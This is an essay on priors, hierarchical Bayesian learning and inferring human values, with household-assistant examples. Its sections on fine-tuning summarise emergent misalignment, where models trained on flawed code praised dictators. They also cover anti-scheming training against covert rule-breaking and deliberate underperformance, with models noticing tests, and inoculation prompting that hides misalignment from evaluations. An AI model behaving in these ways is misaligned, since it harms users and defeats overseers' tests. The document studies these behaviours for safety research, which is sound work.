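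Its answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time with new invented users and 70% of the time with real people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an automated judge scored the answers for the invented users and the 87% covers several kinds of task. But 70% is well above 50%, so a prior learned from invented users can help with real people. Singh and colleagues found that the invented users' data had to be both varied and self-consistent for this to work, and they kept revising any persona that was too vague to produce a clear preference. These decisions about what a person is like became part of the prior, although real people are often vague or inconsistent.

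### The choice or the topic?

A model can improve when given a person's past comparisons and still learn little from which answers the person chose. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels in the comparisons given to personalised reward models, so that every chosen answer became the rejected one. The swapped labels would come from someone with exactly the opposite tastes, yet only 14% of the predictions that had been right before the swap changed.

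The models did use the comparisons. In one case, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on easier clues, such as which questions the person had asked before. Similarly, an assistant might notice a train track and some wet paintings, conclude that a family with young children lives there, and do whatever such families usually want. It could be right most of the time without noticing that these parents put the track away.

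The proposed repair stores the comparisons in a small set of weights inside the model instead of in the prompt. Each comparison changes the weights by

step size × v × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

where v is a direction that the model associates with higher reward. Swapping the labels now reverses the change. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods. The improvement came from settling something by hand: the designers now specify how a choice should alter the model, which the earlier systems had to work out for themselves.

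General ability does not seem to remove the difficulty. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any domain, though nearly perfect scores were possible.

### What pretraining supplies

The largest learned priors belong to language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. *Everything Is Prediction* sets out a Bayesian reading of this. If the text comes from a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as kinds of document or kinds of writer, an ideal predictor calculates

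probability of the next word = Σ over concepts (probability of the word given the concept × probability of the concept given the text so far)

Pretraining sets the prior over concepts, and the prompt is the evidence. After a few lines of a recipe, a model predicts more of the recipe. Real models only partly fit this description. For instance, their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, even where the order would not affect an ideal learner's predictions.

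This prior results from the designers' choice of text, type of network and the goal of predicting words. Nobody writes it down, and the designers have no simple way to read it afterwards. It covers, among other things, what sort of character might be speaking, and later training can change which character the model tends to produce.

### When narrow training changes general conduct

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples, which can have surprisingly wide effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about unrelated subjects.

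The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions: it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not inflate the rate.

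Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, but with requests explaining that the code was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the code was the same, it cannot alone have caused the broad misalignment.

One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about who would write it. As an invented example, suppose the model starts by giving 97% probability to an author who is careful about everything, 1% to one who is reckless about everything, and 2% to one who is reckless only about code. Thousands of flawed programs rule out the careful author. The two reckless authors are equally likely to write such programs, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 2, and the probability of general recklessness rises from 1% to 33%. When the request mentions a security course, a careful author would supply the same flawed code,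 so the probabilities hardly move.

This account also predicts that general recklessness should become much more likely if the bad examples cover medicine, finance and sport as well as code, because they are then evidence against the author being reckless only about code. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed and spread it across four domains. Broad misalignment increased by more than the variety of the data or a simple merging of separately trained models could explain. Similarly, drawing two marbles from each of many bags reveals more about the stack than drawing many from one bag.

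Several studies have found signs that the general character existed in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to a model without this fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

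Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models, connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for the likely source and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. They describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven.

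### Rival explanations

All of this suggests that fine-tuning draws on something the model acquired in pretraining. It does not establish that the model infers a character from its data, which remains one hypothesis among several. Nadaf contrasts that hypothesis with an "accumulation" account, in which training pushes the parameters in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that the model learns the broad solution because the training procedure finds it more easily than the narrow one. It also proposes that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment.

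Not all of Nadaf's findings support the inference account. Blocking the reckless pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, which may be the only reason it prevented the misalignment. One version of the inference account predicts that a model can move along the reckless direction with almost no disruption to what it learned before, but Nadaf found that this movement disrupted earlier learning more than movement in random directions did. Nadaf also did not reproduce the security-course contrast. Fine-tuning on the plain flawed code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning on the version for a course produced 4.5% to 8.0%. A small difference in the expected direction did appear in the first step of training. All of these measurements come from one fairly small model, and Betley and colleagues' contrast may depend on scale.

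There is a more general reason to expect training to settle on simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that training data rarely determines how a network will behave elsewhere, and that two networks can fit it equally well by quite different means. They use a result about Bayesian learning in which a solution becomes less probable as this quantity grows:

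n × average error + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples and λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose the designers' intended solution has an average error 0.001 lower than a cruder solution's, but a λ 10 higher. The cruder solution stays more probable until n reaches about 117,000. Ordinary training follows this theory only loosely, but the theory shows how training could favor "be reckless" over "be reckless in code and careful everywhere else" without the model inferring anything about an author.

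### Training on principles and reasons

If training on narrow data can make a model's general conduct worse, training on general principles might improve it. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgements replace much of the human feedback. Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, cut the list to a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models they trained became harmless assistants that no longer expressed a desire for things like power, although the principle did not mention power. Longer lists still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

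In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

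The security-course experiment isolates the role of reasons better, because the training code stays the same and only its stated purpose changes. Developers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. But *Knowingly Wrong* reports a finding by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) that this can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. The stated reason may have taught these models when to misbehave. Diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can also hide misalignment in this way.

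Training on a principle requires designers to write less than any other method here, sometimes only a sentence. The model has to supply the meaning of "best for humanity" from what it learned in pretraining. People wrote the pretraining text, so it contains far more about what they value than a designer could write down. It also contains the villains that Vetter and colleagues found there.

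## Does adding levels shrink the fixed assumptions or only move them?

A designer who trains a model on one broad principle may or may not have assumed less than one who writes a long list of rules, depending on how assumptions are measured. The measure could be whether any fixed assumptions remain, how long they take to state, how much they influence the learner's conclusions, or which conclusions they exclude. Adding a level of learning can improve one of these measures without changing another.

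### Something always stays fixed

A hierarchical learner has a single prior that never changes, although it seems to replace a smaller prior with a better one as it gains experience.

Suppose the household assistant considers two overhypotheses equally likely: the children's games matter most in 80% of homes, or they matter most in 20%. In all other homes, clear rooms matter most. Averaging over the two gives a 50% chance that games matter most in any one home. The chance that they matter most in both of two homes is ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34%. The same method gives the probabilities of the other combinations.

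| First home | Second home | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Games | 34% |
| Games | Clear rooms | 16% |
| Clear rooms | Games | 16% |
| Clear rooms | Clear rooms | 34% |

The table no longer includes overhypotheses, but it still determines everything the assistant will learn about the second home from the first. If the first home cares most about games, the probability that the second does too rises to 34 ÷ (34 + 16), or 68%. An assistant that reasoned through the levels would first raise the probability of the 80% rule from 50% to 80%, and then get the same 68%.

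In general, let θ₁ to θₙ stand for what each of n homes values, and let h range over the overhypotheses. Then

P(θ₁, …, θₙ) = Σ_h P(h) × P(θ₁ | h) × … × P(θₙ | h)

If P(h) comes from a higher level, a similar sum over that level replaces it. With any finite number of levels, the result is a fixed probability for each combination of values across all the homes. The averaging has to cover the homes jointly, because an assistant that averaged for each home separately would start at 50% in every home and learn nothing from one home about the next.

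Statisticians have argued about this since the 1950s. I. J. Good, an early advocate of hierarchical models, recounts the dispute in a chapter of *Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980). In 1954 L. J. Savage passed on an objection from Max Woodbury: someone who uses a second layer of probabilities to describe their uncertainty about the first can average over it and still get a single sharp number. Good accepted the point but did not consider it an objection, because he saw the levels as a way to reach better probabilities. Savage also complained that there was no reason to stop at the second level. Good replied that he stops when he expects another level to take more effort than it is worth.

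Cozzi (2010), in *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures*, expresses the same fact in terms of information. The higher levels affect the data only through the lowest one, so

information in the data about all levels together = information in the data about the lowest level

Here "information" means the average reduction in uncertainty. A hierarchy can divide this information into more useful parts, but it does not increase the total.

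Designers need the joint prior even if they do not specify a hierarchy. An assistant might treat homes as exchangeable, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on the order in which it encounters them. According to *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996), any coherent analysis of such data still requires a joint probability distribution over all the parameters.

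Every finite hierarchy therefore keeps some fixed assumptions. But checking only whether any remain is a crude test, because a prior with one adjustable number and a prior that spells out every family's wishes fail it equally.

### How long the assumptions take to state

Kemp and colleagues recommend adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. In their marble model, the top level is a single number, λ.

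Adding levels can make a prior much shorter to state. Suppose the assistant will serve 20 homes, each with one of two main concerns, one of which is games. Listing the prior in full takes a probability for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. If the homes are exchangeable, only the number that care most about games matters, so 21 probabilities are enough. A hierarchical model can generate all 21 from one sentence saying that some unknown share of homes care most about games and that every share is equally likely.

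Most of that saving comes from the substantial assumption that the homes are exchangeable. That assumption prevents the assistant from learning, for example, that concern for games is fading from year to year.

The sentence is also short only for a reader who already knows what a home is and what it means to care most about something. A fairer measure would be

total length = length of the language + length of the top level written in that language

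The marble model's language includes the bell-like and tapering curves that link the levels, the idea of a colour, and a record of which marbles came from which bag. When Kemp and colleagues applied the model to toddlers learning names, they allowed for ten shapes, ten colours, ten textures and two sizes. They also assumed that the learner could recognise an unfamiliar shape as a kind of shape. Goodman and colleagues' causal learner likewise began with a logical language in which someone had already written the candidate laws.

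If designers can choose any language, they can make the top level as short as they like. For example, in a language with one symbol for "what this person would want after careful reflection", a specification of human values is one symbol long.

The mathematical theory of description length limits this trick. For any two general-purpose programming languages, A and B,

shortest description in A ≤ shortest description in B + length of a program that translates B into A

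The translator's length doesn't depend on what is being described. It is negligible next to a very long description, so the complexity of the thing described is about the same in both languages. But a top-level prior is supposed to be short, and the translator can easily be longer than the prior. For the one-symbol language, the translator would have to contain the whole account of human values that the symbol abbreviates.

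A rich language may still be worth specifying, because designers have to write it only once. Suppose the language takes 20,000 bits, the top level takes 100, and writing out one family's wishes by hand takes 1,000. The hierarchy is then longer than the handwritten lists for up to 20 families and shorter for 21 or more. If the same language is also used for learning about objects, words and causes, only part of its length should be counted towards values. The details of each family's wishes are still needed, but the family now supplies them through its behaviour, and it knows them better than the designer does.

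A short top level can also be worse than a slightly longer one. Good favoured using as few top-level parameters as possible, and one of his models estimates the probability of each possible outcome as

(times this outcome occurred + k) ÷ (total observations + k × number of possible outcomes)

The single number k controls how strongly the estimates move toward equality, and the learner can infer k from the data. In the discussion that Bernardo and colleagues printed after Good's chapter, Thomas Leonard objected that this formula ignores the order of the outcomes.

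The objection matters whenever outcomes have a natural order, as toy counts do. Suppose a family can leave out anything from zero to ten toys, and the assistant has seen five toys on four evenings and seven toys on four others. With k at 1, the formula gives five toys a probability of 26% and six toys 5%, the same as zero toys. Six and zero also get equal probabilities at every other value of k, so learning k from other families cannot correct the mistake. Leonard's model used a second parameter, which let observations of one outcome raise the probability of neighbouring outcomes.

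### How far the top level pulls the answer

A long assumption may affect a learner's conclusions much less than a single number does. These effects are easy to calculate in a chain of normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

Let θ₁ be the number of toys a family likes to leave out. It varies around the average for the street, θ₂, which varies around the average for the neighbourhood, θ₃, and so on up to level L. The topmost average varies around a number m, which the designer fixes. The assistant watches the family for one evening and counts y toys. Each step has a variance of 1:

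θ_L ~ Normal(m, 1)
θ_j ~ Normal(θ_(j+1), 1), for every level below the top
y ~ Normal(θ₁, 1)

The variances of independent steps add up, so before the evening's count the family's preference has a variance of L around m. Bayes' rule weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance, which is 1/L for m and 1 for y. This gives

estimate of θ₁ = (L × y + m) ÷ (L + 1)

At the other end of the chain, L steps separate the count from the topmost average, so the weights swap places:

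estimate of θ_L = (y + L × m) ÷ (L + 1)

The table shows the results when the designer's m is 5 and the assistant counts 11 toys.

| Learned levels | Weight of m in the estimate for the family | Estimate for the family | Weight of the count in the estimate for the top learned level | Estimate for the top learned level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 8.0 | 1/2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 9.0 | 1/3 | 7.0 |
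| 4 | 1/5 | 9.8 | 1/5 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10.4 | 1/10 | 5.6 |

Adding levels reduces the influence of the designer's number on the estimate for the family and, at exactly the same rate, the influence of the evidence on the top level. With nine levels, the designer's number has almost no effect on how the assistant tidies this family's home, but it still almost entirely determines the assistant's estimate of the topmost average.

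In this example, adding levels reduces the weight on m only because it increases the total prior variance. A single prior for the family with mean m and variance L gives the same estimate. If each step instead had a variance of 1/L, so that the total stayed at 1, m would keep half the weight however many levels were added.

### When many families share a level

The levels start to do real work when several families sit under the same one. Suppose the assistant has watched n families in one town for an evening each. The town average has a variance of 1 around m, each family has a variance of 1 around the town average, and each count has a variance of 1 around the family's preference. The weight of m in the estimate of the town average is then

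2 ÷ (n + 2)

After 18 families it is 1/10, and after 198 it is 1/100.

A separate wide prior for each family cannot do this. After the assistant has watched a nineteenth home for one evening, a separate prior with the same total variance still gives m a weight of one third, compared with about 5% in the hierarchical model. Here the extra level has reduced the designer's influence, because evidence from other families has replaced the designer's number.

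Each higher level has fewer cases to learn from. If a thousand families lived in 50 towns in five countries, the assistant would have a thousand examples of how families vary but only five of how countries do. Berger and Strawderman (1996), in *Choice of Hierarchical Priors*, note that statisticians often neglect the top-level prior because they expect it, usually correctly, to matter less than the rest of the model, but warn that its effect can be substantial when there are few groups for each top-level parameter.

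A flat prior does not remove the difficulty. One common choice gives equal weight to every possible overall average and every possible variance between groups. Berger and Strawderman prove that with four or more groups, some other method has an average squared error that is never larger than that of the estimates from this prior, whatever the true values are, and is sometimes smaller.

### Good's maxim and its price

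Good held that probabilities become vaguer, or "woollier", at higher levels, but also that "the higher the type [level] the less the wooliness matters", provided the calculations do not become too complicated. One of his reasons was that scientists agree fairly often, which they would not do if vagueness at the top had much effect. That is weak evidence, since scientists might also agree because they share the same top-level assumptions. A more direct reason was that, in his work on whether several outcomes are equally likely, moderate changes to the third-level prior made little difference to the result.

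Leonard thought this model was more sensitive than Good supposed. Very large values of k all lead to nearly the same prediction, that every outcome is equally likely, and the data never quite rule them out. Raising the prior curve for k by one millionth across a range of a million very large values would be invisible on a graph, but it would put half of the prior probability in that range. Leonard concluded that a tiny change to the prior at large enough values of k can always have a substantial effect on the learner's conclusions.

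Another participant in the discussion, Morris DeGroot, thought he agreed with the maxim and described a related theorem that he and Prem Goel later published in 1981. As Cozzi presents it, the theorem applies to any hierarchy in which each level depends only on the one above. In such a hierarchy, data change the learner's beliefs less at each higher level. This holds for any of a broad family of measures of the distance between the learner's distributions before and after it sees the data.

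In the chain of normal distributions, the average information that one evening's count gives about level j is

½ × log₂((L + 1) ÷ j) bits

With nine levels, this comes to 1.66 bits about the family and 0.08 bits about the topmost average. Because the top level is so far from the family, a careless choice there has little effect on the family's estimate, but the data can also do little to correct that choice.

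The theorem does not cover every way of measuring information. Goel and DeGroot found cases in which the data are more informative about the second level than the first, using measures based on how much the data reduce uncertainty. Variance can produce such a reversal because it depends on the units. If the assistant records a family's preference in boxes of ten toys and the town average in single toys, the same count might reduce the variance of the family's preference by about 1 and the variance of the town average by about 33.

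The theorem is also consistent with the blessing of abstraction, in which the general rule is learned before the particular facts, because the theorem compares whole levels. In the example with 18 families in one town, the counts provide 10.7 bits about all 18 preferences together, 1.7 bits about the town average, and 1.0 bit about any one family's preference. The assistant can therefore learn more about the town average than about any one family, even though it learns most about the families as a group.

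### Sharing the cost of a bias

In machine learning, "bias" can mean anything that leads a learner to favour some hypotheses over others, including its choice of hypothesis space. Experts usually choose this bias by hand. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) studies a learner that chooses it from experience. The learner has a collection of hypothesis spaces and looks for one that contains good solutions to many tasks.

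*Learning Model Bias*, a short paper that Baxter wrote in the mid-1990s, shows how tasks can share the cost of this search. If the learner works on n suitable tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each is at most proportional to

a + b ÷ n

Roughly, a is the number of examples each task needs for itself, and b is the number needed to find a suitable bias. If a is 10 and b is 990, and we ignore the constant of proportionality, a learner with one task needs up to 1,000 examples. With ten tasks it needs up to 109 for each, and with 99 tasks up to 20 for each. The total number of examples grows as tasks are added, but the number used to find the bias does not.

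This is the best case for learning from many people. A few observations of each of many families replace an expert's insight or a thousand observations of one family. This also fits the calculation for the town, where the designer's number lost its influence as more families were added.

The guarantee depends on Baxter's central assumption that all the tasks come from one environment of related tasks. If they do, a hypothesis space that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from that environment. Families who buy a household robot may well form such an environment, but the bound does not cover a monastery, a hospital ward or people born a century later. The designer also has to supply the collection of hypothesis spaces, and if none of them suits the tasks, training on more tasks will not produce one that does.

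### What the top level rules out

Influence can fade with experience, but exclusion cannot. Under a hierarchical model, the prior probability of a hypothesis θ about one home is

P(θ) = Σ_h P(h) × P(θ | h)

This sum is zero when every overhypothesis with nonzero probability assigns zero probability to θ. The probability of θ then stays at zero, however many homes the assistant visits. A hypothesis that starts with a small but nonzero probability can still become likely if some evidence separates it from its rivals. For example, one that starts at one in a million needs about 20 observations that each double its odds to become as likely as not.

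A new level can enlarge the hypothesis space only if the designer puts more into it. Suppose the assistant at first considers only two possible main concerns for a family, games and clear rooms. The designer then adds a level that draws on a list of 1,000 concerns. If a grandfather's distress at changes in the room is on the list, the assistant can now discover it, but it will need more evidence, because identifying one of 1,000 equally likely concerns takes about ten bits instead of one. The assistant still cannot represent a family with no main concern, and another level above the list would not change that unless it also allowed families of a different form.

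Some learners seem to outgrow the possibilities they started with. Some neural networks add new units as they learn, and Kemp and colleagues have a model that introduces new kinds of category when the data require them. They explain this appearance by separating two meanings of "hypothesis space". The first is the set of hypotheses the learner is currently considering, which can grow. The second is the set of all states of knowledge the learner could reach under any possible stream of input, so a network that adds units had all its possible enlargements in that space from the start.

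The second meaning is the right one for deciding what a design excludes, but it is hard to apply to a large neural network. Such a network can represent so many functions that it may strictly exclude few hypotheses. A designer would have more reason to worry about hypotheses that the network could represent but that training would almost never reach.

### Could a learner favour nothing?

If a designer treats every possible way the world could be as equally likely, to avoid excluding or favouring any, then no learning method can be expected to predict unseen cases better than any other. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, show this.

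In the example of the 20 homes, suppose the assistant gives each of the 1,048,576 combinations the same probability. It visits 19 homes and finds that all of them care most about games. Only two combinations fit what it has seen, one in which the last home also cares most about games and one in which it does not. These are still equally likely, so the assistant has learned nothing about the last home. A method that always predicts more of the same will be right in half of the combinations, as will a method that always predicts a change.

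Extra levels cannot help, because averaging over them would have to give back the same equal probabilities. In the earlier table for two homes, all four entries would be 25%, and the first home would give no information about the second. Under the one-sentence prior, by contrast, every share of games-loving homes is equally likely. After 19 games-loving homes out of 19, that prior gives a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, that the twentieth is games-loving too. The observations are the same in both cases, so the difference between 50% and 95% comes entirely from the prior.

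The usual reply is that the actual world is not a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Nearly all of the million combinations have no pattern. Treating them as equally likely puts the probability that all 20 homes have the same main concern at two in a million, which is far too low because people share a biology and often a culture. A learner that expects regularities can do far better than chance in a world that contains them.

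This reply rightly limits what the theorems prove. They show that learning requires some assumption, but not that the assumption must be long or about values. A general expectation that similar cases turn out similarly might be enough for much of the learning. But that expectation is still an assumption. Someone has to say in which respects cases count as similar, and the evidence that the world is regular comes from past regularities, which a learner with the uniform prior would not extend to new cases.

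### What has to be innate?

Psychologists have long had a version of this argument, about how much of the mind is innate. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, points out that both sides accept some innate structure and disagree about what kind. Empiricists propose a few ways of learning that work in every domain. Nativists propose many mechanisms or bodies of knowledge, each serving one domain, such as recognising faces or learning a grammar.

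Colombo quotes Amy Perfors and colleagues, who argue that adding levels to a hierarchical model, while specifying as little as possible at the top, brings it "increasingly close to the classical empiricist proposal". Colombo agrees that the constraints from the top weaken as the number of levels grows. In the chain of normal distributions, the top level's influence does weaken as long as each added level adds uncertainty, but a longer chain still rules out whatever its top level rules out.

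Colombo nevertheless concludes that the Bayesian approach vindicates neither side. A prior may describe something innate or learned, and only experiments can determine which. For example, people tend to assume that light comes from overhead when they judge whether a shaded shape bulges outward or inward. This assumption seemed innate when chickens reared in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from above. But human adults shifted the assumed direction of the light toward the side after training in which they felt the true shapes, and the shift carried over to a different task. Children also rely on the assumption more as they grow older.

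The learning rule adds fixed assumptions that don't appear in the hierarchy's list of priors. Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible in practice for rich problems, so any real learner uses an approximation, and each approximation suits some kinds of data better than others. Colombo compares Gibbs sampling, which needs all the data at once and has to start again when more arrive, with particle filtering, which processes data one piece at a time. Some methods also assume that the answer has a particular mathematical form, and they produce an answer of that form however much data they receive. Meta-learning can replace some of these fixed choices, as DiscoRL did with its learning rule, but the outer loop then needs a procedure of its own.

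Colombo also remarks that researchers made similar claims for neural networks more than 25 years earlier. That debate produced what the philosopher Andy Clark called minimal rationalism, the view that one should build in the smallest set of biases that will lead to the necessary knowledge in a realistic environment. How much a designer must build in then depends on what the environment reliably provides, and a child's environment includes adults who name objects, enforce rules and respond to affection.

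The models that come closest to the empiricist proposal learn about objects, words and causes. Models of moral learning have so far had more specific assumptions built in. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner started with meta-values, some concern for other people and an attachment to a caregiver, and their simulations do not show how a more general top level could produce any of these.

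## What can no amount of behaviour reveal about values?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner started with its meta-values and the assumption that people usually choose the option with the higher utility. A learner needs some such assumption because what a person does depends on both what they want and how they decide, and an observer sees only the combined result.

Learning about causes can also involve two unknowns. The children in Lucas and colleagues' experiments had to work out which blocks were blickets and how many blickets it took to activate the machine. A few more tests with the blocks would have ruled out most wrong combinations of answers, but with values, some wrong combinations fit the results of every possible test.

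### The coffee-drinker

Suppose a woman takes coffee instead of tea every morning. She may love coffee and choose well, or she may hate it and always choose the drink she likes less. Under both explanations, the probability that she takes coffee is 1, so observing her choice doesn't change the odds between them. If a household assistant starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the first explanation, it will still be at 99 to 1 after a thousand mornings.

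Her choices reveal no more about her values if she has occasional lapses. The feedback model for choices between a language model's answers can also describe her choice of drinks, if the assistant first multiplies the difference in value by β, a measure of how reliably she picks the better drink. If β is 3 and coffee is worth 1 more than tea to her, she takes coffee 95% of the time. If β is −3 and coffee is worth 1 less, she still takes coffee 95% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. Offering hot chocolate or raising the price of coffee does not settle which drink she values more, because the mistaken woman's feelings about chocolate and money could be reversed too.

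The two explanations require opposite actions from an assistant, which should brew coffee to please the coffee-lover but hide the tin to please the coffee-hater. Hardly anyone would take the coffee-hater explanation seriously, but the 99 to 1 odds against it came entirely from the prior.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call a person's way of deciding a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

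p(R) = π

The machine is assumed to know the person's whole policy, π, from the start. It can then predict everything the person will do, so more observation cannot help. Its only remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Acting on a guess is also risky. Everitt and colleagues proved earlier that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

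Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy:

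| How the person decides | What the person wants | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | Reward of 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | Reward of 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the smallest immediate reward | Reward of −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |

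A preference for simplicity therefore puts these three among the leading candidates. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair also produces a mirror image, as with the coffee-hater. The reversal takes only a few extra symbols, so the mirror image is about as simple as the true pair. Either one could be slightly shorter, depending on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone does not determine the size of such biases, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes. This part of the argument is weaker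 than the rest, but the mirror image does not depend on it.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the absurd pairs remain simple even if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not the mirror image, which divides the complexity in the same way as the true pair.

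### A mirrored population

Studying many people together may not help a hierarchical learner separate what people value from how well they choose. Suppose the assistant assumes that everyone shares one type of planner, and it learns both this type and how tastes vary. It watches a thousand people at breakfast, and 700 of them take coffee. This could be because people choose the drink they prefer and 70% prefer coffee, or because people always choose the drink they like less and 70% prefer tea.

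For each person, the probability of the observed choices is the same under both explanations. After n people,

odds in favour of good choosing = starting odds × 1ⁿ

Observing a thousand people thus multiplies the odds by one a thousand times, so the assistant still can't tell whether the coffee-drinkers enjoy their coffee. It does learn how common each habit is, and if people are consistent, it can predict someone's next breakfast from a single observation.

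Adding levels for towns and countries above the individuals doesn't solve the problem, because the mirrored explanation then reverses the wants at every level. It fails only if the top-level prior assigns different probabilities to a set of wants and its reverse, and in that case the choice between them comes from the prior.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about one person who plans the same way across many tasks. Even if that person is perfectly rational, their behaviour also fits someone minimising the opposite reward.

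### Learning how people decide

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming how people make decisions, since a wrong assumption can badly mislead a learner. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and did not want to lose sleep and still miss the deadline.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn planning errors from data, using simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn both how an agent planned and which rewards it sought. Different combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour, so the researchers tried two kinds of assumption to choose between them.

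In one version, the network had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, it had no true rewards, and training relied on the assumption that demonstrators were close to rational. The network began by imitating a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

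The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that an agent earned when it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards, averaged over twelve kinds of demonstrator.

| What the learner assumed | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators choose perfectly | 67% |
| Demonstrators choose well, with random errors | 80% |
| Known rewards in most tasks | 90% |
| Demonstrators are close to rational, with errors to be learned | 86% |
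| Neither known rewards nor near-rationality | 3% |

The version in the last row predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 72% of a rational demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality. A model can therefore predict what someone will do accurately even if it has learned almost nothing about what they want.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their method because its neural networks planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was rational, an exact planner that correctly assumed this recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the networks recovered about 87%. That loss was larger than the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases.

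*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) later avoided the loss by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling a planner. The network scored close to the maximum with every kind of demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' test. It could also infer rewards from gestures, in which a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go without picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

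In other tests the arm reached for the wrong place, at the extreme the mirror image of the goal. The network performed well as long as the error was consistent. It could also interpret a perfectly mistaken coffee-hater if its training included enough people correctly labelled as coffee-haters. But Schwarzer and colleagues' method needs the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. It also learned from up to 1,280 simulated tasks for which the simulator supplied the true rewards, and nobody has such labels for what people ultimately value.

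### Where the missing assumption could come from

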